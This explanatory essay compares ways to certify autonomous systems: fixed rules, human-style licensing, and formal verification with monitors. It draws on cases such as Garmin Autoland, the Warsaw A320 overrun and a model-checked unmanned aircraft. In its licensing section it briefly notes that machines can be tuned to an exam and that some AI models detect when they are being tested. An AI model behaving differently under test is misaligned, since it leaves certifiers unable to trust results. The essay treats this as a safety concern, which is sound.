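|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Best candidate for automation, if sensors report the state and the error reliably | Holding an aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed |
| Rule-based | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested | Control of a nuclear reactor |
| Knowledge-based | Use automation to organise, filter and combine data | A system that applies treatment guidelines for high blood pressure, with doctors guiding it |
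| Expertise | Human reasoning is superior, with automation as a teammate | Judging quickly what to do after an unfamiliar failure |

Her case for automating skills is strong. People find it very hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes on a task that needs constant attention, and their muscles respond about half a second late. An autopilot has neither problem. But the level of a task doesn't by itself determine whether it can be automated. Drivers can easily follow a traffic officer's gestures, but in 2014 this was extremely hard for a driverless car because computer vision coped badly with uncertainty. Surgeons still guided robotic instruments by remote control because the sensors weren't reliable enough to close the control loop without a surgeon.

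At the rule level, automation is brittle. A route planner finds the best path using only the variables its designers thought important, so it may send a vehicle towards an accident or a storm because it has no information about either. An automated system can carry out a procedure more consistently than a person would, but a bad sensor reading can lead it to choose the wrong procedure.

Cummings concluded that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially expertise, was "for now" beyond computers. In her view, even IBM's Watson, which many people took for a counterexample, was searching large databases and matching patterns in a setting with little uncertainty. To show how immature machine learning was, she cited a program that had learned from unlabelled images and could recognise cats with 15.8 per cent accuracy. That example was a fair measure of the technology then, but it also shows that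 her judgement is dated.

Cummings didn't want a strict separation, either. In an experiment on which she was lead author, one operator supervised several robots in a search task, and the team did up to 50 per cent better when the operator could coach the automation than when the automation worked alone. She also cited Air France flight 447 as a case in which leaving the problem to people failed. When ice caused false airspeed readings in 2009, the pilots couldn't cope with the uncertainty, which she blamed on a lack of the necessary knowledge or expertise. She restated the framework for autonomous systems in *Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) and has also made proposals for certifying them.

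### Deterministic, specified and correct

Determinism only makes a controller's behaviour repeatable, though people who defend fixed rules often treat it as the property that makes those rules safe to certify. A controller is specified by rules if somebody has written down what it must do in each condition. It is correct, in the sense that matters to passengers, if it does the right thing for the situation.

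A controller can have any of these properties without the others. MCAS followed a written rule repeatably, but was wrong on both of the flights that crashed. Cummings mentions driverless mining trucks that drove so precisely that they wore ruts in the ground, and their makers had to program in some variation. Engineers can fully write down a rule such as "shift the path sideways by a random amount, up to one metre" and check that the truck never exceeds that limit, but they can't predict exactly where it will drive next.

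A trained neural network can be deterministic without following any written rule. Engineers train the networks that companies are now trying to put into aircraft while still on the ground, then freeze the weights. "Same input, same output every time," said Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, on a panel described by Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*. *WG-114*, the page for the artificial intelligence working group at the standards body EUROCAE, refers to systems with "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is mostly wrong for these networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues caution that a network may behave slightly differently on an aircraft's small computer than on the powerful machines that trained it, so engineers have to check the installed version.

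Determinism is useful to a certifier because one test of an input shows what the system will do whenever that exact input recurs. It doesn't show what the system will do with untested inputs. An engineer can predict how the landing-gear horn will treat those by reading its rule, which gives the same result at 300 feet as at 499. For a network that looks for aircraft in camera images, the certifier has no written rule connecting the tested images to the rest, and two nearly identical images could produce different answers, each of them repeatable.

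Software can also follow its specification and still be unsafe. Holloway found that DO-178C implicitly assumes that software won't contribute to unsafe conditions if it meets its requirements. This holds only if other engineers have identified the hazards properly and turned them into the right requirements. Rushby accordingly distinguishes a software case, which argues for correctness, from a system case, which argues for safety. The first position has very good methods for the software case, but for the system case it depends on the foresight of the people who wrote the requirements.

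### Where regulators stand

Regulators currently keep machine learning out of the most critical functions, much as this position would recommend, but they are preparing to admit it elsewhere. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. The paper sorts applications into four levels by the relation between the system and its user. At level 0, the system processes information with no link to decisions. At level 1, it assists a person, and at level 2, it can decide or act under a person's oversight. At level 3, "advanced automation", it needs little or no human intervention while it runs.

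On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares for levels 1 and 2, where a person still works with the system. The specifications are still a draft. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

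A concept paper that EASA released on 3 June 2026 goes further, covering level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. When EASA (2026) opened the paper for comment, it referred to operations in which the human user might be remote or absent. Such operations are plainly outside the first position, because nobody would be there to handle the unforeseen. But the paper is guidance under discussion and does not permit anyone to fly such a system. Comments closed on 12 August.

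The technical standard for developing and checking machine-learning components, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are writing it jointly. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA's initial policy is also limited to levels C and D, and to systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for some uses, such as recognising runway signs, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level.

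Whether an authority has yet approved any such function depends on what counts as approval. The FAA has agreed how Collins can show that a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude meets the regulations, which is a step short of certifying an installed product. The case was deliberately easy, since the function is at level D and the pilot can ignore it. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers presumably have correct answers to compare its outputs with.

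A harder test is PilotEye, which uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images. AIN (2025) reported in June that PilotEye's developer, Daedalean, was seeking level C certification from both the FAA and EASA, had finished two of four audits, and expected a certificate by the end of the year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later quoted the head of EASA's AI programme as saying that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. No announcement of a certificate seems to have followed. Schwinn, of PilotEye's co-developer Avidyne, told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had already been used in aviation to analyse engine data, but not in a critical real-time application.

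A strict version of the first position would rule out even the altitude function, because nobody wrote its rules. Regulators have adopted a milder version, which allows a learned function when a pilot can catch its mistakes and the harm is limited. The FAA also wants applicants to write requirements for measurable properties of a trained network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. These requirements provide part of what a written rule does, since the authority can learn from them how often the network may be wrong, though not in which situations.

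### Garmin Autoland

Fixed rules can handle some emergencies from beginning to end. Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot has not touched the controls for some time. According to King Air Magazine, Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019, the FAA first certified it in 2020, and over 1,700 aircraft have it.

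Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Two pilots were flying an otherwise empty King Air B200 out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway and landed safely. The pilots were conscious throughout, but they left the system on and watched it, ready to take over. The operator said they did this because of cloud, mountains, icing and not knowing why the pressure had failed.

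This is close to the first position's division of labour. Garmin's engineers worked out in advance what makes an airport suitable and how to land there, without knowing which emergency would require it. The pilots judged whether an unexplained failure was a good reason to let the system continue. This is only one flight, and the account of the crew's reasoning comes from their employer, but the system did a difficult job as designed.

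However, Autoland repeatedly and wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and the tower controller treated the aircraft as one that had lost radio contact. A loss of pressure is good evidence that pilots may be unconscious, but these two had their masks on. The operator described the emergency functions as "binary (all-or-nothing)", so the crew could not keep the parts they wanted and correct the rest. The wrong assumption did no harm here. If the pilots had been unconscious, the announcement would have been true, but nobody on board could have dealt with anything Garmin's engineers had missed.

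### The Warsaw overrun

The 1993 accident at Warsaw is the standard example used against relying on rules. On 14 September, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of the runway after landing in severe weather, and two people died. Harper, working partly from his memory of media reports, mainly blames air traffic control for misinforming the pilots about the wind. The pilots set the wrong speed and bank angle for the actual conditions and touched down too fast. The wings were still producing lift, so the aircraft's weight didn't settle evenly on its wheels.

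The A320 used load sensors in the landing gear to detect whether it was properly on the ground. Until they registered enough weight, the logic blocked the wheel brakes and the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that slow the aircraft after landing. Both stayed off for a considerable part of the landing run, and by the time they came on, there wasn't enough runway left to stop.

No component had broken, and the logic worked as its designers intended. A developer could take a rule like this through every step of DO-178C, with complete traceability and full coverage, because waiting for the weight was itself the requirement. The pilots could presumably tell that they were on the ground, but their knowledge played no part in the decision, which is a problem for a position meant to leave the unforeseen to people.

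Harper replied that the logic was right. Braking on unevenly loaded wheels can send an aircraft off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as bad as running off the end. The crew might also still escape by taking off again. In his view, the accident happened despite the system's correct decision because external conditions had left no safe decision about the brakes.

This is more convincing for the brakes than for the spoilers. Spoilers destroy lift, so raising them would have helped put weight on the wheels, and holding them back until the wheels bore weight delayed this. Still, designers have good reason to hold spoilers back until an aircraft has landed, because raising them too early can make the aircraft drop. A pilot override would bring back some of that danger. Someone had to weigh a rare overrun against a rare premature deployment, and the designers did so years earlier,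 with time to think, though without this particular landing in mind.

A more flexible controller would have involved the same choice. It might have combined wheel speed, radio height and the force of the touchdown to determine that the aircraft had landed. It might also have done so a second too early on some other flight, and the authority would have had to approve the controller without a rule to inspect. With the fixed rule, anyone could see after the Warsaw accident which condition had kept the spoilers from deploying, and argue about changing it.

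Harper also concluded that if wind, bad information and similar disturbances can cause an accident even when the controller decides correctly, the total risk cannot fall below the rate of such accidents. He doubted that anyone could claim a failure rate of one in a billion per hour for a system that deals with its surroundings by itself, and suggested that there might be little point in making its internal failures rarer than about a tenth of the rate of such accidents. The one-in-a-billion figure came from a time when pilots handled the weather. When an automatic system takes over this part of their work, its risk includes accidents that the calculation left out.

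## Second position: license the machine on its performance, as people are licensed

Authorities approve knowledge-based behaviour whenever they license a person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor operator for a particular plant after watching the operator deal with a sample of problems and checking the operator's training and medical fitness. It has no list of everything the operator may have to do. Supporters of the second position would license flexible machines in the same way, allowing them to operate within stated limits based on demonstrated performance.

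Supporters of this position can argue that the first position holds machines to a standard that nobody applies to the people who take over from them. No certifier has ever traced a captain's decisions back to written requirements. If a few hours in a simulator are good evidence about a captain, they should be some evidence about a machine, which can take the test far more often. An examiner could repeat the same engine failure ten thousand times, changing the height and wind slightly each time, and the results would apply to every identical copy of the machine.

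### What licences test in people

Most of what examiners test is skill-based or rule-based, and authorities rely on other requirements for much of the rest.

| Licence | Skill | Rule | Knowledge | Checked in other ways, or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver | Steering, braking, parking | Signs, priority, speed limits | Little, beyond whatever the traffic happens to present | Minimum age, supervised practice, common sense |
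| Pilot | Landing, holding height and heading | Airspace rules, checklists | Choosing where to land after a simulated engine failure | Flying hours, medical fitness, the wish to survive |
| Nuclear operator | Handling the controls | Normal, abnormal and emergency procedures | Diagnosing faults and changing strategy when equipment fails | Training, experience, medical fitness |

The nuclear examination tests reasoning more thoroughly than an ordinary driving test. The NRC describes it in *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021), last revised in 2021. Candidates for a reactor operator's licence first take a 75-question multiple-choice paper. Between 38 and 45 of the questions must test comprehension or analysis, and the NRC rejects any question that candidates could answer by looking it up in the reference material provided. At least a tenth of the questions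 must be new, to prevent candidates from passing by memorising old papers.

In the walkthrough, one examiner watches one candidate carry out selected tasks in the control room simulator and around the plant. In one of the NRC's examples, the candidate reopens the valves on the main steam lines, and then a steam line breaks. The candidate must isolate the break within about eight minutes of the first alarms, before two areas of the plant reach their maximum safe temperatures. This is mostly rule-based work, but the candidate has to notice that the task has changed. If the performance leaves doubts, the examiner asks questions to find out what the candidate understands.

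The simulator test comes closest to testing the knowledge level. Up to three candidates work as a crew, and the examiners grade each one separately. The crew faces instrument and component failures during ordinary operations, then a major disturbance that sets off the plant's protective systems. At least one failure has to affect the crew after they enter the emergency procedures, and it should influence their choice of strategy. The NRC gives the example of a high-pressure pump that fails to start during a leak of cooling water. The crew has to change strategy if the leak is small and no other such pump is available, but not if the leak is large.

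Even so, the scenario writer must list the expected actions in order beforehand, with a measurable standard for each critical one. The NRC also tells writers not to let one fault completely hide the symptoms of another, because candidates might miss it and leave the examiners with nothing to grade. This keeps the examination fair, but symptoms can be hidden in a real accident, as the high pressurizer level at Three Mile Island showed. Candidates who pass have shown that they can reason about faults an examiner thought of, and the NRC infers that they'll probably cope with some others.

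Part of the support for that inference comes from outside the examination. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, notes that credentialing can include verifying a candidate's education as well as examination results. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes the final step in qualifying a US Navy pilot as largely a matter of trust. Navy engineers clear an aircraft as safe on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it, and a commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions.

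Costello wanted a method for aircraft that have no such pilot. He broke pilots' tasks down into basic requirements, specified the limits within which an aircraft could act autonomously, and developed a protocol for keeping its software within them. He also analysed flight tests of an autonomous system doing a pilot's task. The system succeeded in controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This was one system doing one task, but supporters of fixed rules would expect this kind of failure. Supporters of licensing could reply that the tests had worked, since they showed that the system wasn't ready.

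### From human licences to machine requirements

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes using human licences to work out what to require of a machine. Certifiers would list the abilities that examiners test in people, then work out how to test each one in software. A simulator may be enough for physical skills. Written exams test people's knowledge by relying on their limited memory, which means they have to understand a subject to answer questions on it. Software could store all the answers without being able to apply them, so certifiers would put it in situations where it has to use the knowledge, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties.

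They would then list the abilities that examiners never test because nearly everyone has them. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, can recognise a bad noise they've never heard before, and want to stay alive. They would also notice if a wing came off. No regulation tells pilots to keep checking for this, so engineers would have to think of it themselves and design the system to detect it.

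Certifiers would also need to decide when the machine may break a rule. Fisher and colleagues imagine a drone that is about to crash and can either come down in a populated area or cross a forbidden boundary into an empty one. It should cross the boundary and tell air traffic control. For such cases they add a layer of principles above the machine's rules. Certifiers would then look at the controls and displays, which designers made for human hands, reaction times and kinds of confusion. They could keep the controls and displays, add a separate connection for the software, or replace them.

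The procedure also removes some requirements. Nobody needs to check whether software is aggressive or resents criticism, and an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't have to be able to land.

The hardest part is listing what people take for granted. Somebody thought of the missing wing, so engineers can now prepare for it, but they can't know what else belongs on the list. Writing complete requirements for a rule-based controller poses much the same problem. Licensing reduces it somewhat, because a varied enough examination might expose a gap in the machine's common sense that nobody had listed.

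### Cummings on outperforming people

In 2014, Cummings advised engineers to leave knowledge-based work mainly to people. She later studied how authorities might certify machines to do it, including in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2018). At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she described how a few pieces of tape could make a computer vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. An examiner who sees a person read ordinary road signs can safely assume that the person will recognise a stop sign with tape on it. The examiner can't assume this of a machine and has to look for weaknesses that people don't have.

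*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which draws on Cummings's time as a US Navy fighter pilot, argues for meaningful human certification of offensive autonomous weapons, instead of the ban that campaigners wanted on those beyond "meaningful human control". Commanders would decide beforehand which targets were legitimate and under what conditions. The makers would have to prove that the weapon could identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances.

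Cummings's main evidence was how badly people perform under pressure. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors. People were in control throughout, but they had too little time and poor information. Cummings judged that the Tomahawk cruise missile already outperformed pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. No machine met the standard for moving targets in 2019, because vision systems failed too easily, for example when shown a school bus lying on its side.

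She wanted people to certify the choice of target as well as the weapon. In 1999, an American guided bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the CIA had supplied coordinates for the wrong building, an error that even a perfectly accurate weapon would not have corrected.

Cummings acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to show that a machine outperforms people at a complex, safety-critical task. Engineers didn't know how to test such a machine for errors or predict what it would do in unforeseen conditions. It's also unclear which people to compare it with. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* points out that pilots vary widely in ability, so a machine could be better than many of them and worse than the best.

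An average over all flights would also be a poor measure of performance at the knowledge level. Most flights are routine, so a machine could beat the average pilot by holding its course more precisely and never skipping a checklist item. It might still do worse than Sullenberger did after losing both engines over New York. To compare them on emergencies alone, an authority would need many emergencies that people and machines had both faced, and the unforeseen ones are rare and all different. Cummings's standard is therefore most useful for common tasks with plenty of human results to compare with, such as city driving.

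### Evidence-based licensure

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, developed a fuller scheme for the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) compare the scheme to a driver's licence, which permits someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes but is not proof beyond all doubt that they will drive well. One of their examples is an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft that plans its own route to a target.

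The developers first write down what the aircraft must do, such as avoid crashing into obstacles. They divide this into narrower claims, such as that the aircraft can detect buildings in flight. For each claim, they need a way of judging the aircraft's behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It consists of a standard, a method of comparing behaviour with it, and a score. A computer program can judge the behaviour in many cases, and human experts do so in others.

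An oracle can judge behaviour in hindsight. Anyone can see that getting stuck was a bad result, even though choosing a good path across rough ground may be hard. This is a major advantage over the tests in DO-178C. For instance, an examiner could have graded flight 1549's landing on the Hudson without having specified it in advance.

Next, the developers test parts of the system in a simulated environment and replace simulated parts with real ones until they are testing the whole aircraft. They combine the results into what Tate and colleagues call a dependability case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The evidence can include mathematical proofs, test results, experience with similar systems and the developer's track record.

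The authority then licenses whatever the evidence supports. If strong winds make the aircraft more likely to hit trees and power lines, its first licence might cover only light winds over flat ground. The next licences could add stronger winds or obstructed ground, but not both, and a later one could cover general use. Records from real missions count as evidence for a wider licence. After a design change, or after a learning system has changed its own behaviour, the developers must test again and the authority must renew the licence. The authority can recall the aircraft if monitoring shows that its decisions increasingly differ from the standard.

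The scheme depends on people continuing to compare behaviour with a standard after they build a check into the system. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers built their test for misaligned data into the software that handled such errors but didn't set a standard for how well that software should work. As a result, they didn't know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

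In 2016, the scheme was partly a research programme. Its designers thought existing methods insufficient for fielding systems that learn, and had no established way to combine licences for separate parts into a licence for the whole. In a summary, *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) added that testers must examine how a system reaches its decisions. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it, or not understood that trees are solid. It may also have planned its path badly, or hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. Tate argued that certifiers could trust a system in untested situations if it consistently acted for the right reasons. A driving examiner can find out some of this by asking the candidate. For a machine, developers would have to build in instruments that record its internal decisions, and examiners would have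 to be able to interpret the records.

### What a sixteen-year-old already knows

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that most American states require drivers to be at least sixteen as well as to pass a driving test. A twelve-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows every traffic rule still can't get even a learner's permit. States expect drivers to be mature enough to notice when something is wrong, stop safely after a failure, improvise in strange situations and allow for other people's mistakes. A short road test doesn't measure these abilities well. It doesn't have to when the candidate is a person of a certain age, but a machine could pass the same test without having them.

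Koopman also points out that failing an acceptance test can show that software is unsafe, but passing one cannot show that it is safe. He would want evidence of rigorous engineering before any driving test, as the machine's equivalent of requiring a human driver to be sixteen. This would bring back part of the first position, which emphasises how developers do their work.

His objection is very strong against a road test on its own. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who proposed a driver's test for autonomous vehicles in 2024, described it as a check of basic competence and admitted that no test could prevent all crashes (Fortune, 2024). Even a basic test would help in the United States, where companies certify their own vehicles. Liu said that Europe and China already had third-party testing (Transport Topics, *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*).

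Koopman's point is weaker against evidence-based licensure, which can consider the engineering process and the system's history. But no document about a new machine is quite as informative as a teenager's age, because authorities have watched millions of sixteen-year-olds take the test and then seen how they drove. They know much less about how a new machine's test result relates to its later behaviour. Developers can also tune a machine closely to a particular examination, and some AI models can now detect signs that they are being tested.

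Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. They may well be right about trust, since most people have taken a driving test or know someone who has, and hardly anyone has read a software standard. But people trust the test partly because of what they know about human candidates, so its familiarity may lead them to trust a machine that lacks the abilities they take for granted in people.

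For a motor show in Munich in 2025, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the show's organisers offered developers a symbolic "Autonomous Driver Licence" for driving in real traffic, from country roads to the city centre. TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* promised entrants a data set covering the entire test track, and the inspection company DEKRA tested the vehicles beforehand. This was a reasonable way to run a safe public demonstration, but a candidate who has studied the whole route has less opportunity to show how it handles the unexpected.

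### Graduated permission, limits and withdrawal

Supporters of licensing can reply that an authority doesn't have to rely on one test. Learner drivers start under supervision, and several authorities have treated machines similarly. Kopytoff's *Will we need a learner's permit for self-driving cars?* (2014) reports that California began requiring permits for experiments with self-driving cars on public roads in September 2014. According to TÜV Nord's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026), German trials of driverless vehicles start with a safety driver, who should no longer be needed after about two years. A developer of autonomous shuttles, writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), proposed adopting the system used to test new medicines.

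Teenagers mature and improve with practice during supervised driving, whereas a car with fixed software stays the same while the authority learns more about it. The delay is therefore useful only if somebody collects the evidence and acts on it. Supervision also sometimes fails, as it did in 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

An authority can also restrict where the machine operates. Germany approves the type of vehicle first and then its operating area, according to eMove360. In June 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the country's association of technical inspection bodies, presented the results of a rehearsal of the second step in Berlin, using a TUM research car called Edgar. The rehearsal included a real drive, although the approval was fictitious. An earlier rehearsal had left out the drive because no vehicle was available, according to the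 TÜV-Verband's project description. Examining a car on the streets where it will operate makes the test more relevant, and restricting it to those streets makes surprises less frequent, although it could still meet a driver going the wrong way.

Finally, an authority can withdraw permission after a failure. In 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless taxi run by Cruise then struck her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her. Most newly licensed drivers would have got out to check where she was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Automotive Fleet counts the incident among the industry's main setbacks.

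Withdrawing a machine's licence can take every copy of the faulty software off the road at once, whereas suspending a bad driver removes only that driver. Until the licence is withdrawn, however, every copy operates with the fault. An authority may accept this risk for taxis, where one failure usually harms a few people and the rest of the fleet can stop the same day. The risk is much harder to accept for an airliner or a nuclear plant, where the failure that reveals the fault could be a catastrophe.

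## Third position: verify the machine's reasoning, or confine what it can do

Licensing a machine on its performance can leave a fault in every copy until the fault causes an accident. Supporters of the third position want stronger evidence before a flexible machine enters service, and they believe engineers can provide it without writing down the right action for every situation. Engineers can write the machine's decision-making in a form that a computer can search exhaustively, and prove that it never breaks certain requirements. Or they can leave the decision-making unverified and confine it with a simple, verified monitor that takes over before the machine can do serious harm. Either way, the authority approves a short list of statements, such as "this aircraft never leaves its assigned airspace", and leaves all other decisions to the machine.

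### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues, who proposed deriving a machine's requirements from pilots' licences, also divided an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles continuous control. The rules layer contains explicit descriptions of required behaviour, such as the Rules of the Air, aviation's traffic code. The principles layer contains more abstract principles, often ranked by priority, for exceptional situations. It corresponds to airmanship, the good judgement people expect of a competent pilot even where no regulation mentions it.

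| Layer | What it contains | Example from aviation | Closest of Rasmussen's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous feedback control | Autopilot | Skill-based |
| Rules | Explicit required behaviour | Rules of the Air | Rule-based |
| Principles | Ranked principles for exceptional situations | Airmanship | Knowledge-based, but only partly |

The principles layer and the knowledge level overlap less than their positions in the table suggest. An operator working out where the water in a closed pipe could be going is reasoning about how the plant works, and ranking principles won't help locate the leak. Principles mostly determine which goal or rule matters more, the step at the top of Rasmussen's decision ladder. After losing both engines, Sullenberger had to predict how far the aircraft would glide and judge that ditching was better than risking a crash in the city. A machine with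 excellent principles for making that judgement could still be unable to predict the glide distance.

The principles layer also differs from Rasmussen's knowledge level, which people use when no rule fits, because it covers cases where a rule fits but the machine should break it, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of an empty road to get round an obstacle. People move a task between Rasmussen's levels by practising it, whereas engineers decide in advance which decisions belong to which layer.

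Separating the layers appeals to certifiers mainly because each layer can be checked by its own method. Continuous control needs the mathematics of motion, while explicit rules and principles suit logical methods. Explicit reasoning also lets an investigator find out why a machine acted. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding looks like the only way to avoid a crash. Only the first is a plain malfunction, but the second may still be illegal. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations. Somebody has to rank the principles, and engineers can't do that from logic alone.

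### A program made of beliefs, goals and plans

The most detailed example is an unmanned aircraft that existed only in a flight simulator. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues had a program called the Executive make the aircraft's high-level decisions. The Executive stores beliefs, such as "the altitude is 1,000 feet", and goals, such as "complete the mission". These words are labels for data, and Webster and colleagues stress that they don't attribute human beliefs or desires to the software.

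Plans connect the beliefs and goals to actions. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. One of the Executive's plans starts when it acquires the goal of completing its mission. If the Executive has no belief that it is connected to the aircraft's other systems, and no belief about which phase of flight it is in, it sends a request to connect. It then requests updates from the fuel gauge, the navigation system, air traffic control and the other systems, one at a time, and adds their answers to its beliefs. A separate planner calculates routes, and a flight control system moves the control surfaces.

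Model checking is an automatic search of all the states of a formal model to see whether a stated property always holds. An ordinary test follows one path through a program, but a model checker follows every branch from the start, such as one in which the sensor reports another aircraft and one in which it doesn't, and checks the property at each step. If the property fails, the checker stops and prints the sequence of events that led to the failure. If it finishes every branch without finding a failure, the property holds for that model.

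Webster and colleagues used a checker that runs the Executive's actual code, so they didn't have to trust a simplified copy of the program, but they still had to model its surroundings. The number of paths an exhaustive search must cover grows exponentially. Twenty independent yes-or-no inputs already give over a million combinations. The Executive queries its systems in turn partly to keep the number of states down.

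### The 500-foot rule as a formula

Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties, eight based on the Rules of the Air and fifteen on interviews with experts on airmanship. Some state things nobody would tell a human pilot, for example that the Executive must stop trying to complete a mission once it is complete.

Among the Rules of the Air is a British one that forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission. The first formal version, slightly shortened, reads:

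□( B(alert500) ∧ ¬B(on ground) ⇒ ◇B(emergencyAvoid) )

The square means "always", B means "the Executive believes", and the diamond means "sooner or later". The other symbols are "and", "not" and "implies", and "on ground" stands for a list of five phases that includes take-off and landing. The model checker confirmed that the formula holds: whenever the Executive believes that the sensor has given a 500-foot warning, and doesn't believe it is in any of those phases, it will sooner or later believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance.

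But the formula is much weaker than the English rule. It contains no distance, and "sooner or later" sets no deadline, so an aircraft that began to turn after passing the other one would satisfy it. To check the rule as a pilot would understand it, Webster and colleagues built a second model that included the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. The property then became simpler:

□¬B(separationUnsafe)

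The model adds the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, so the formula requires that they never come that close. In the scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't change course. The Executive turns right when its sensor detects the other aircraft, then resumes its route. The checker tried about a thousand sensor ranges, from roughly 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held for all of them.

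Webster and colleagues then compared the model with the flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the model aircraft changed heading instantly while the simulated one took time to turn. After they added a realistic turn rate to the model, the distance fell to 929 feet, and the property still held.

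Both figures are well above 500 feet, but the revised model still overestimates the separation in the simulator by 109 feet. If the model had given 550 feet for another manoeuvre, the checker would have passed it, although a similar error would have meant a simulated separation of about 440 feet. The comparison with the simulator was therefore as important as the proof. The proof also covered only one kind of encounter, with a single intruder approaching head-on at the same altitude.

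### A fault that the simulated flights missed

The best evidence for the method comes from a failed check that the Executive would eventually delete every fuel reading. An old reading left in its memory could give the Executive two different fuel levels at once, and it might then approve a route using the wrong one.

The checker found a violation in under six minutes. The Executive received fuel readings at three points in a flight, but its plans deleted them at every point except the start, when the aircraft was planning to taxi. Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion to one of the plans and ran the check again, which took almost two hours and found no errors.

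The simulated flights hadn't exposed the fault because the aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel. A tester could have found it by sending the aircraft towards its destination with too little fuel to land, but nobody had. The checker found the fault without anyone having to think of that scenario, but somebody first had to suspect that old fuel readings might be a problem and write the property.

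### What the proofs leave out

Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were accurate, that the planner always chose routes clear of other aircraft, that the flight control system carried out the Executive's commands, and that a remote pilot could take over at any time. MCAS would have violated the first assumption because it acted on an inaccurate sensor.

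A proof also can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote. A model checker could have correctly proved that the A320 at Warsaw would never raise its ground spoilers before its sensors indicated that it had landed, and the spoilers would still have come up late.

A more realistic model doesn't always give a more general result. If the Executive's only information about an intruder is a single yes-or-no alert, the checker can cover every possible alert by trying both values. A detailed model can represent distances, but it may leave out some situations. For instance, if no simulated aircraft ever approaches head-on, the checker never reaches the part of the program that responds to one. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

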